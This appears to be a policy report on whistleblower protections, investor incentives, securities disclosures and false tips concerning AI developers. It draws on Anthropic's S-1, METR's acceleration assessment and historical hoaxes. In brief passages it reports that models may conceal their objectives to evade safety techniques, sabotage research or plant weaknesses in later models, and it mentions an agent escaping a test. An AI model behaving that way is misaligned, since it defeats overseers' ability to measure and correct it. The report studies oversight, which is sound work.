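New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect at the start of 2027, puts safety and reporting duties on large developers much as SB 53 does. It has no whistleblower section, but one is less necessary than it was in California, because New York's general employment law already protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Illinois has a similar standard. Most leading AI developers, however, have their headquarters in California.

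The EU protects a much wider group of people. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers employees, former employees, the self-employed, shareholders, directors, and anyone working for a company's contractors, subcontractors or suppliers. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Protection still depends on reporting a breach, but ignoring a danger is often a breach, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

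The directive also overrides confidentiality agreements and trade-secret claims when the person had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. But it applies through the national laws of EU countries. A researcher in San Francisco can write to the European Commission's AI Office, but could find it very hard to challenge a dismissal in California under European law.

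### Who may tell whom

The table sets out the main protections. The federal column describes a proposal, including the extension to contractors in the defence-bill amendment.

| Who speaks | California and US law now | Proposed federal law | EU law on breaches of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | To the government or a responsible manager, about suspected lawbreaking; some safety staff also about catastrophic danger; to the SEC, about securities violations | To the government or inside the company, about lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger | To the company or an authority; to the public in limited cases |
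| Former employee | To the SEC, about securities violations; other protection is uncertain | As for an employee | As for an employee |
| Contractor | To the SEC, about securities violations; section 1102.5 and SB 53 cover only employees | As for an employee, under the amendment | As for an employee |
| Cloud partner | Its individual staff to the SEC, about securities violations; nothing for the company itself | Nothing specific | Its individual staff, if it supplies the developer |
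| Investor | An individual to the SEC, about securities violations; nothing for an investment firm | Nothing specific | Individual shareholders |

These laws protect people rather than companies, so they offer little protection to the largest competing insiders. Amazon did not need a whistleblower law when it called the Treasury Secretary about Fable 5, because its researchers had tested a model that anyone could buy. If Microsoft learned through its contract with OpenAI that an unreleased OpenAI model had failed a test, its freedom to tell a regulator would depend mainly on the contract's terms, unless the regulator had the power to demand the information.

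US law gives almost no protection to employees who talk to journalists. Section 1102.5 and SB 53 do not cover them, and Bullock and Arnold expect that the federal bill would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups either. If one of the three researchers had been The Information's source, OpenAI could probably have dismissed that person lawfully, even if the article was accurate and important. The EU directive protects someone who goes public, but normally only if official channels have failed to act in time, there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or be unlikely to work.

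An independent evaluator is neither a public authority nor part of the developer's management, although the developer has invited it in. An employee who talks to it relies on the developer's permission, and the developer decides how far that permission goes. OpenAI and METR could have written down what Korbak was free to share, with a promise not to punish honest mistakes. Another possible approach comes from the EU directive, which lets companies use an outside body to run their internal reporting channel. An evaluator with that role could receive protected reports from staff.

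### The case for confidentiality

AI developers have good reasons to control what their employees tell outsiders, most clearly security. A full account of how an agent escaped from a test could help someone else's agent do the same. LawAI warns that a whistleblower law protecting every public disclosure could make it easier for criminals or foreign governments to copy a dangerous ability.

Trade secrets are the next concern. If the law protected anything an employee said about an advanced model, a company could hire a rival's engineers and learn the rival's methods without fear of a lawsuit. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research. Balesni's work came close to this problem because he was negotiating about model designs across several companies, including competitors of OpenAI. He says he removed the sensitive details, but OpenAI had a legitimate interest in checking. METR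 also works with several developers, so a secret OpenAI shares with it could accidentally reach a competitor.

Confidentiality also helps people argue honestly inside a company. A manager who expects an email to end up in the newspaper may not put a worry about a launch in writing. The missing record can then hurt oversight, because courts and investigators depend on written records. Sutskever sent his memo about Altman as a disappearing email because he feared leaks, which could have left no copy for a court to request.

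These arguments are much stronger against publication than against a confidential report to an official. An agency that can keep secrets does not have to publish an attack method or pass a design to a competitor, which is partly why Bullock and Arnold recommend a secure government hotline or office. Sharing with an evaluator is harder to assess. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's published report, which limited the risk of the report revealing a secret, but an evaluator can still be hacked or have a careless employee. The harm Korbak's messages could have done depends on what they contained and how METR stored them, and OpenAI has disclosed neither.

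## Investors and stock-market filings

US whistleblower law does not protect investment firms, so what a firm can tell an overseer depends mainly on its contract with the developer. A private developer can also decide which investors learn anything. It loses some of that control when it sells shares to the public, because it must then give every buyer the same account of its risks, and buyers can sue if it leaves out something important. Anthropic went public in autumn 2026, while METR was measuring how much AI had sped up the company's research.

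### OpenAI's terms for investors who back rivals

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank, according to S&P Global (2024). It also asked its investors not to fund five companies it considered close competitors, according to Reuters' *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* (2024). The Decoder's *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion, asks investors to avoid funding rivals* (2024) listed them as Anthropic, xAI, Perplexity, Glean and Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, and noted that the request was not legally binding. Clark's *Will OpenAI’s Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic—or Help It?* pointed out that investors had once routinely avoided backing direct competitors, but that many were now buying stakes in several AI companies to hedge.

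The idea of asking investors not to back competitors seems to predate the funding round. techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* reposted messages from the Musk trial in which one of OpenAI's leaders thought the company had the leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to invest in competitors. The messages discuss a director who had co-founded Inflection. That description fits Reid Hoffman, who left the board in 2023, which would date the messages to that year or earlier.

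Altman later said under oath that OpenAI would end investors' access to its confidential information if they took active stakes in competitors. Restricting access matters more to oversight than the request did, because it changes which investors would know about a problem.

Suppose a fund has $200 million in OpenAI and $600 million in a rival, and that news of a safety failure would cut OpenAI's value by 10% and raise the rival's by 5%. The fund would lose $20 million on OpenAI and gain $30 million on the rival, so it would profit if the news came out. A fund with the same stake in OpenAI and nothing in the rival would lose $20 million. If OpenAI stops briefing the first fund but continues to brief the second, only the fund that would lose money by exposing the failure will hear about it.

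The condition has an ordinary justification, since a fund with a seat on a rival's board could reveal OpenAI's product plans as easily as its safety problems. But an active stake normally brings influence over a company, so a fund that held a large block of a rival's shares passively might keep both its access and its motive to speak. Funds that invest equally in both companies have little motive to speak. With $200 million in each, the first fund would lose $20 million by speaking and gain only $10 million.

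The condition matters less to Microsoft than to a purely financial investor, because Microsoft also has a licence to OpenAI's models that does not depend on shareholder briefings.

### What a public offering changes

Before a US company sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement with the SEC. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if that statement contains a false claim about a material fact or omits a material fact it should have included. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Buyers don't have to prove the company meant to mislead them.

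The banks that sell the shares, called underwriters, are liable as well unless they made a reasonable investigation. Anthropic had 22 underwriters, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). They had good reason to question the company's statements about safety, but banks have no special skill in testing AI models and earn their main fee only if the sale goes ahead. The SEC does not vouch for the filing's accuracy either, and Anthropic had to warn readers of this on the cover.

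A listing also reduces differences in what investors know. Under the SEC's Regulation FD, a listed company that gives important information to selected investors generally has to publish it, unless they have agreed to keep it confidential. Once shares are listed, short sellers can profit from bad news. They borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back at a lower price, so they gain by finding a hidden problem and publicising it, as they have done in other industries. But they have no right to information from the company, and insider-trading law makes it risky for them to trade on a document that an employee leaked. To investigate an AI developer, they would have to rely mostly on released models, public records and former staff.

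When a company makes detailed statements about safety to investors, its employees can also safely report more. An employee who knows that one of those statements is false may have a securities violation to report to the SEC.

### Anthropic's warnings about its own research

Anthropic filed the first version of its S-1 on 26 October. It told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". It warned that models that behaved badly could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in later models. It also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, which might make their safety harder to measure. Nolan (2026) quotes these passages in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, along with a warning that the whole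 insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

Much of this was already public. Anthropic had said in an August risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it merged into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The filing put a number on that share, but the number would not have surprised a regulator who had read the August report.

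More recently, Anthropic made statements about a threshold in its safety policy. The policy treats AI-driven progress as dramatic when one year brings as much improvement as two would have at the earlier pace. Doubling each researcher's productivity does not count, since a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for a training run. AI must also plausibly account for much of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic can meet the threshold by observing or expecting such a doubling, or by having a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

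*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions of the filing. The table lists them in order with two other documents Anthropic published.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | Original filing | No current model designated as over the threshold; the company might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened |
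| 2 November | First amendment | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold; it had in the past noticed an acceleration only afterwards |
| 9 November | Safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model probably does not meet the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

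The last two entries are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

The 2 November edit, which changed what might happen to what had already happened, is easy to overlook. The Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023 for presenting something that had already occurred as only a possibility. Anthropic's lawyers would have known those cases, though nobody outside the company can say whether the cases prompted the edit. The public learned from the edit that a leading developer had once sped up significantly without noticing at the time, which is the failure its threshold is meant to prevent.

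Zinner found no separate announcement of the 10 November decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public appears to have learned of it from the securities filing. It is less clear whether securities law caused the disclosure. Anthropic was about to sell shares and would have taken a legal risk by leaving the decision out, but it had also promised to publish more about acceleration, and METR had just published its own findings. Rijo read the first amendment mainly as an update of the accounts rather than a response to questions from the SEC. The SEC normally releases its correspondence with a company no sooner than 20 business days after finishing a review, so outsiders may later learn whether its staff asked for any of the new wording.

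Meeting the threshold has few immediate consequences that outsiders can see. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". Under its policy, it plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for dangerous behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. These measures could help catch a model that is sabotaging research, and could also make it easier to identify an employee who leaks a document.

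### What METR saw and could not publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, between the two amendments. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw test scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but did not ask for or receive access to those models.

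Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal polls in which staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

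METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August report with a private one. Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97. At that rate, two years of progress would take a year and less than six days, and the uncertainty in the estimate is far larger than that difference. The public statement was literally consistent with the private estimate, but it gave readers a false impression of how close the company was to its threshold.

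METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) judged the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate, partly because Anthropic's summary of a small staff survey counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted that report's conclusion because of other evidence.

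Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Rivalry reduced what outsiders could learn, because the evidence that would let the public check METR's estimate could also help a competitor go faster. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to withhold it, and arguably a safety reason too. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

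The missing evidence included forecasts for future models. Anthropic based its 10 November decision partly on expectations about such models, so neither investors nor the public can properly test the decision. They know the company says it has met the threshold, but not which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

### Material to investors, dangerous to the public

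Investors can lose no more than they put in, so a danger to the public may hardly matter to them. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 in 10,000 risk each year of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected cost to the public is $1 billion a year. Shareholders can lose at most $1 trillion, so their expected loss is $100 million a year, or 0.01% of the company's value. Losing a large customer could easily matter more to the share price, so a reasonable investor might ignore the accident risk, even though a regulator should not.

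Companies also have a reason to list every risk they can think of, since a clear warning is a useful defence if something goes wrong. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic used 93 of 335 pages for its risk factors, against 38 pages for SpaceX. A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) put Anthropic's section at 69,800 words. Length is a poor measure of danger, though, since the second-longest section, at 50,400 words, was from the quantum-computing company Quantinuum.

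Mills called the warnings the wildest risk factors in the history of public offerings, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought they understated the danger and treated the problem of controlling AI as fairly routine. Both views are defensible. A sentence about risks to humanity is startling in a prospectus, but a regulator learns much less from it than from Anthropic's admission that it had missed an earlier acceleration.

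Acceleration is also part of what Anthropic is selling. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and thinks Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. An investor could therefore see the news about the threshold as a reason to buy. That makes the news weak evidence that a company would disclose a safety fact that was purely bad for business, such as a failed test that should have delayed a profitable model.

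Alarmed shareholders can sell, but they have little power to make Anthropic explain itself. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and the company's trust generally elects most directors. Shareholders who want to keep their shares may prefer that nobody asks awkward questions, because an honest answer could lower the share price. Even Amazon's warning about Fable 5 did not rely on anything it had learned as a shareholder.

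Shareholders can sue, but lawsuits usually come late. Damages under section 11 depend on the shares being worth less than the buyer paid, with the purchase price capped at the offer price, so a false statement about safety that never lowers the share price is hardly worth suing over. Since 1995, federal law has also generally paused discovery in securities cases until the judge decides whether the complaint is strong enough to proceed. Shareholders therefore need fairly specific evidence of a misleading statement before they can compel the company to hand over its internal test results.

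## False, exaggerated and planted claims

A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can expect a lawsuit, but an unnamed source or a rival posting on social media risks much less by being wrong. Some of their claims are false, and others are true but leave out facts that would change a listener's conclusion. Others exaggerate the severity of a real event, as Anthropic thought had happened with Amazon's finding about Fable 5. Sometimes several reports come from one source, which makes a claim seem much better confirmed than it is.

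### The letter about Q*

Just after Altman returned to OpenAI in November 2023, Reuters published *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023). It cited two unnamed people who said that several researchers had sent the board a letter warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The discovery was a project called Q*, whose model could do grade-school mathematics. The sources described the letter as one item on a longer list of grievances that led the board to dismiss Altman.

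Reuters said it had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do. Its sources did not specify what danger the letter described. But the story sounded plausible, partly because Altman had told a conference the day before his dismissal that he had recently been in the room for a major advance.

One source also said that Murati, a senior executive, had mentioned Q* to employees and told them about the letter, which seemed to confirm the story. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that Murati had only told staff what the media were about to report, without commenting on whether it was accurate. If that is right, the press's own enquiries probably prompted her message, which the source then gave reporters as evidence for their story.

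Other journalists soon contradicted the report. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* quoted The Verge, whose source said the board never received such a letter and research progress played no part in the dismissal. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* also reported that no letter about Q* had reached the board. These denials came from unnamed sources too, possibly the same person. Murati said on the record that the events had nothing to do with AI safety, according to BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q* AI Breakthrough?*.

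The best evidence came from Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman. In a May 2024 interview reported by Fortune (2024), she disputed the idea that a technological advance had frightened the directors, and said the board had dismissed him for dishonesty. She had little reason to hide a dangerous discovery, since it would have made the board's decision look much better.

Researchers may still have written a letter that the board never saw. In an early version of its article, Reuters reported that they "sent" the directors a letter. In a later version, it reported that they "wrote a letter to" the directors, which leaves open whether anyone delivered it. The claim that Q* helped cause the dismissal is probably false, but some staff may well have been worried about Q*.

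Musk promoted a different letter that week. It had appeared briefly on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and was supposedly from OpenAI staff who had seen "a disturbing pattern of deceit and manipulation" by Altman and Brockman. "These seem like concerns worth investigating," Musk wrote. Platformer reported that the board had never received this letter either, and that it gave few specifics. Witnesses later made similar accusations against Altman under oath. The letter may therefore have been partly right even if no employee wrote it, but nobody could have known that from its contents.

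### Who was paying OpenAI's critics

In 2025 OpenAI suspected that Musk or other competitors were secretly funding small nonprofits that opposed its conversion into a for-profit business. That August it used Musk's lawsuit to serve the nonprofits with subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, counted at least seven subpoenaed groups. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to know who funded them and whether the backers owned stakes in its competitors.

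OpenAI had some grounds for asking. One of the groups, Encode, had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. Another clue was baseless. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that OpenAI suspected a link to Musk because the chair of a group called CANI lived in a house owned by Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street.

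Encode replied that it would hand over nothing because Musk did not fund it. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said in October that OpenAI had not responded since (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, wrote that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". Both men had an interest in denying the link, and Encode did not share its files. But OpenAI made the accusation, and no evidence that Musk paid either group has become public.

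OpenAI also demanded much more than funding information. Johnston said that OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. Calvin said OpenAI had asked for his private communications about SB 53, which was still before the California legislature. Kwon answered that subpoenas were a standard way to gather information and that OpenAI had not opposed the bill. OpenAI could have settled the question about Musk with donor records, whereas it could have used a list of contacts to find out which former employees were talking to its critics. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

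OpenAI was right to think that a rival was working against it behind the scenes. In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that people connected to Musk, at least one of whom he had paid, had circulated dozens of pages of research on Altman. Gizmodo's *In Letter, OpenAI Reportedly Says Elon Musk and Meta Are Coordinating ‘Attacks’* quotes the passage, which mentions shell companies, interviews about Altman's private life and a claim that someone was tracking his flights. Very little of that would help anyone judge whether OpenAI's models were safe. The passage does not connect the nonprofits to the research.

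### Deaths linked to ChatGPT and Tesla

On 20 January 2026 Musk wrote on X, "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT." NDTV reported that he was sharing a post that linked the chatbot to nine deaths, including five suicides, since its release in 2022. The post came from an influencer who mostly covers cryptocurrency, according to Asianet Newsable. Altman replied within hours, calling the cases "tragic and complicated", then brought up deaths linked to Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, and the images that Grok had produced.

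At least some of the deaths are well documented. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide, have sued, and court records include parts of his conversations with ChatGPT. PolitiFact quotes one reply in which the chatbot told him his brother knew only part of him, but it had seen everything and was still his friend. Transcripts like these are much better evidence than a count of deaths, because they show what the chatbot wrote.

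The count is at best true but very selective. Altman wrote that almost a billion people use ChatGPT. If they die by suicide at roughly the worldwide rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, about 90,000 of them will do so every year even if the chatbot has no effect. Nine reported cases can't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers that number. They may also be a small fraction of the cases in which it did harm, since most families never see the conversations. OpenAI, not Musk, has the records that could help answer the question.

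Altman's reply about Autopilot was no more useful, because ChatGPT could be dangerous even if Autopilot is too. The Independent's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman clash over ChatGPT murder-suicide* (2026) presented the exchange as part of the two men's feud. Both men relied on public allegations rather than inside knowledge.

In September 2025 Musk had also revived a theory with much weaker support, that someone had murdered Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had publicly criticised the company. The authorities found that Balaji had died by suicide. His family disputes this, but Fortune (2025) called the murder theory baseless and noted that the outside expert the family hired had not visited the scene.

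### A forged whistleblower

In early January 2026, someone on Reddit claimed to be a software engineer at a large food-delivery company. He wrote that the company gave its drivers a "desperation score" and hid well-paid orders from those who would accept anything. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot drew more than 36 million views on X. Pringle (2026) reported that DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, felt he had to respond and said he would fire anyone who thought such a practice was acceptable.

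Casey Newton, the journalist behind Platformer, contacted the author and later explained in *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* how the story proved to be false. The author sent him a photo of an Uber Eats staff badge and, the next morning, an 18-page technical paper marked "Confidential" on every page. The paper was full of charts and formulas, and Newton admits that it fooled him at first.

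Newton asked whether any current or former colleague could help him understand the paper, and the source replied, "Not really." Newton then gave the picture of the badge to Google's Gemini, which can detect an invisible watermark in images that Google's AI produces. The check indicated that Google AI had made or edited most or all of the picture. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the source said goodbye and later deleted his account. A former engineer at a ride-sharing company also read the paper for Newton and found various mistakes. He explained that real companies describe narrow experiments in such documents and don't write down sinister plans to exploit workers and evade regulators. Another sign of forgery was that the paper supported every accusation in the Reddit post, including those unrelated to its supposed subject.

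Nobody knows why the author posted the AI-generated allegations on Reddit. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter on digital deception, assumed it was a prank. Jones (2026) noted in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* that some news outlets had already lent the allegations credibility by the time journalists exposed the post.

For most of Newton's career, a document like this would have been persuasive largely because it took work to forge. AI can now write one in minutes. Suppose a reporter receives 20 genuine internal documents and two forgeries a year. A new document then has about a 91% chance of being real. If AI tools raise the number of forgeries to 60, the chance falls to 25%, even though the genuine sources are as honest as before.

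Much of the harm from the hoax falls on those honest sources. The hoaxer said he was afraid of getting caught, would not give personal details and could not name a colleague to vouch for him. A frightened engineer at an AI company might say the same. Reporters who have learned from the hoax will ask for more proof of identity, which makes it easier for an employer to trace a leak. Checking for a watermark is safer for the source, but it would have missed a fake badge made with a tool that does not add Google's watermark.

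A similar hoax targeted OpenAI a month later. Around the Super Bowl, a supposedly frustrated employee posted a "leaked" OpenAI advert on Reddit, showing the actor Alexander Skarsgård with a shiny orb and earbuds. OpenAI called it fake, according to Geo News' *OpenAI's ‘leaked' Super Bowl ad with ear buds exposed as fake*. Marketing Brew (2026) reported that a false headline also circulated under the name of the trade publication Ad Age, which debunked it. OpenAI and Anthropic were quarrelling in public over advertising at the time, and Fortune (2026) treated the fabrications as a by-product of that feud, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic was involved.

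These fakes were easy to refute because Ad Age knew what it had published and everyone could see which advert OpenAI broadcast. A forged safety test result would do more damage because people would expect OpenAI to deny it even if it were real.

### The anonymous paper against the B-36

People planted false documents long before AI made them easy to produce. In 1949 the US Navy and Air Force were competing for a shrinking defence budget. That April, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson cancelled a large new aircraft carrier, while the Air Force continued to buy its B-36 bomber. Cedric Worth, a civilian assistant to the Navy's under secretary, wrote an anonymous paper attacking the bomber and alleging that Johnson and the Air Force Secretary had promoted it because of corruption and undue influence.

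*The Revolt of the Admirals*, the Naval History and Heritage Command's official account, describes how the paper spread. Worth gave copies to members of Congress and to Glenn Martin, an aircraft manufacturer who competed with the bomber's maker. Martin made more copies for his influential contacts. Representative James Van Zandt then based a speech to the House on the paper and called for an investigation. A congressman who heard the charge from Martin, from a colleague and on the House floor could easily have believed it had three sources, when all three were repeating Worth.

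Carl Vinson, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, had tried to ignore the paper because it was obviously doubtful, but Van Zandt's resolution forced him to hold hearings, which began on 9 August. No witness or document supported the claim of kickbacks, and at the end of the month Worth admitted that he wrote the paper. Time reported that Worth had admitted the corruption charge was baseless, and that a Navy captain, John Crommelin, later said he had encouraged Worth to write the paper.

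The hearings exposed the falsehood about four months after the paper began to circulate. They also hurt the Navy, because much of the press assumed that its leaders were behind the paper. When naval officers returned to Congress in October to argue that the country needed aircraft carriers, fewer people were inclined to trust them because of Worth's false accusation. Their argument was nevertheless a good one, and when the Korean War broke out the following June, naval aircraft provided most of the early air support for troops on the ground.

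### Which failures are cheap to detect

How hard a claim is to check depends mostly on whether the informant has provided any evidence and on who holds the rest of it.

| Failure | A cheap first check | What can make it expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | Ask for the original document and someone who can vouch for it | There is no document, as with the Q* letter |
| True but selective | Ask how many cases there are in total and what the normal rate is | The developer holds the missing figures |
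| Exaggerated severity | Try the same task on other models | Experts disagree about what the result means |
| One source that looks like several | Ask each informant how they know | The informants are anonymous |

A false claim is often easier to expose when it comes with a forged document than when it comes with no evidence. Newton needed about a day to deal with the badge and the paper. Reuters' story about Q* contained nothing to test, and six months passed before a director disputed it on the record.

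A listener who can question informants can easily detect when one is repeating another, and missing this can make a claim seem much more likely than it is. Suppose a claim starts with a 10% chance of being true, and each informant is four times as likely to make it if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the chance to about 31%, and two independent reports raise it to 64%. If the second informant only heard the claim from the first, the chance is still 31%. An official can ask each informant whether they ran the test or saw the document themselves, but a newspaper reader usually can't, because reporters protect their sources.

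Severity is the hardest of the four to settle, as the dispute over Amazon's finding showed.

### When a suspect motive discredits a true report

A developer can answer any accusation from a competing insider by pointing out what the accuser stands to gain. OpenAI has done so repeatedly with Musk. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) described his offer to buy control of the company as a "fake takeover bid" and asked the judge to stop Musk's attacks. When the judge later refused to throw out his claim that OpenAI had broken a charitable promise, the company called his lawsuit "baseless" and part of a pattern of harassment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Musk lost the case, but it produced sworn testimony about Microsoft's unreviewed test in India, which had taken place regardless of his motives.

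The New Yorker article that described Musk's research on Altman also contained serious allegations about Altman's honesty. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reported that OpenAI wrote to the two states' attorneys general about the article, but asked them to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior". OpenAI also accused him of coordinating with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The suspicion had some basis, since Musk had once texted Zuckerberg to ask whether he would join a bid for OpenAI's intellectual property. This is a reason to check where an allegation about Altman came from, but it does not make the allegation false.

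The motive behind a claim matters most when outsiders have to take the informant's word for it, as with Murati's account of what Altman told her in private. It matters much less when outsiders can check the claim, although the informant may have held back other evidence.

At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt challenged both Musk's motives and his facts. Axios reported that he implied Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge of AI. Savitt also asked whether anyone besides Musk had ever said that Musk's 2015 meeting with President Obama was about AI safety, which another person who knew about the meeting could have answered.

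Outsiders learn very little when OpenAI blames Musk for a report, because it could blame him as easily for a true report as for a false one. A specific denial is more useful because it can be checked. Microsoft's own records could disprove its denial about the India test, and the company had to withdraw it.

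## How other regulators screen tips from interested parties

Nobody knows how often accusations against AI developers prove right, because there have been few of them and experts still disagree about some. Fraud investigators, competition authorities and drug regulators have dealt with self-interested informants for decades. Their records show roughly who speaks up and how often their claims prove right, though most concern broken laws and lost money rather than future dangers.

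### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, asked who first exposed alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and kept 216 after removing those that involved small or foreign companies, were dismissed, or settled for less than $3 million. For each case they read about 800 news articles to find out who set off the exposure. Their answer sometimes differed from the press's. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal instead of Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous as the whistleblower.

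Managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds themselves. Outsiders and employees exposed the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases | Share weighted by settlements and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Journalists | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
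| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| The SEC | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Clients and competitors, who most closely resemble an AI developer's business partners and rivals, exposed seven frauds, most of them smaller ones. Banks exposed none. The number for competitors may be higher, because a rival could have secretly tipped off a journalist or regulator who then got the credit. The count also excludes undiscovered frauds.

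Access and money explain much of the pattern. In the paper's statistical model, a potential informant with a financial incentive was 23 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud, and one without inside access was 15 points less likely. In health care, where employees can often claim a reward for reporting fraud against the government, they exposed 7 of 17 cases, compared with 19 of 135 in other industries.

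Rewards might also attract false accusations. To check, Dyck and colleagues compared the proportion of shareholder suits that their filters had rejected as frivolous in health care and in other industries. They report 37% for health care, but their counts (13 of 30) give 43%. The figure for other industries was 58%. With only 30 health care suits, the difference could be due to chance. Lawyers file shareholder suits after a share price falls, so the comparison is also only an indirect measure of whether employees lie for money.

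### Suits on the government's behalf

The reward in health care comes from the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the US government and keep a share of any money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. The suit stays secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over.

Informants filed a record 1,297 private suits in the year to September 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Private suits accounted for more than $5.3 billion of the year's more than $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. Suits the government joined brought in $3.05 billion, and those it declined to join brought in $2.29 billion, according to the department's *Fraud Statistics*.

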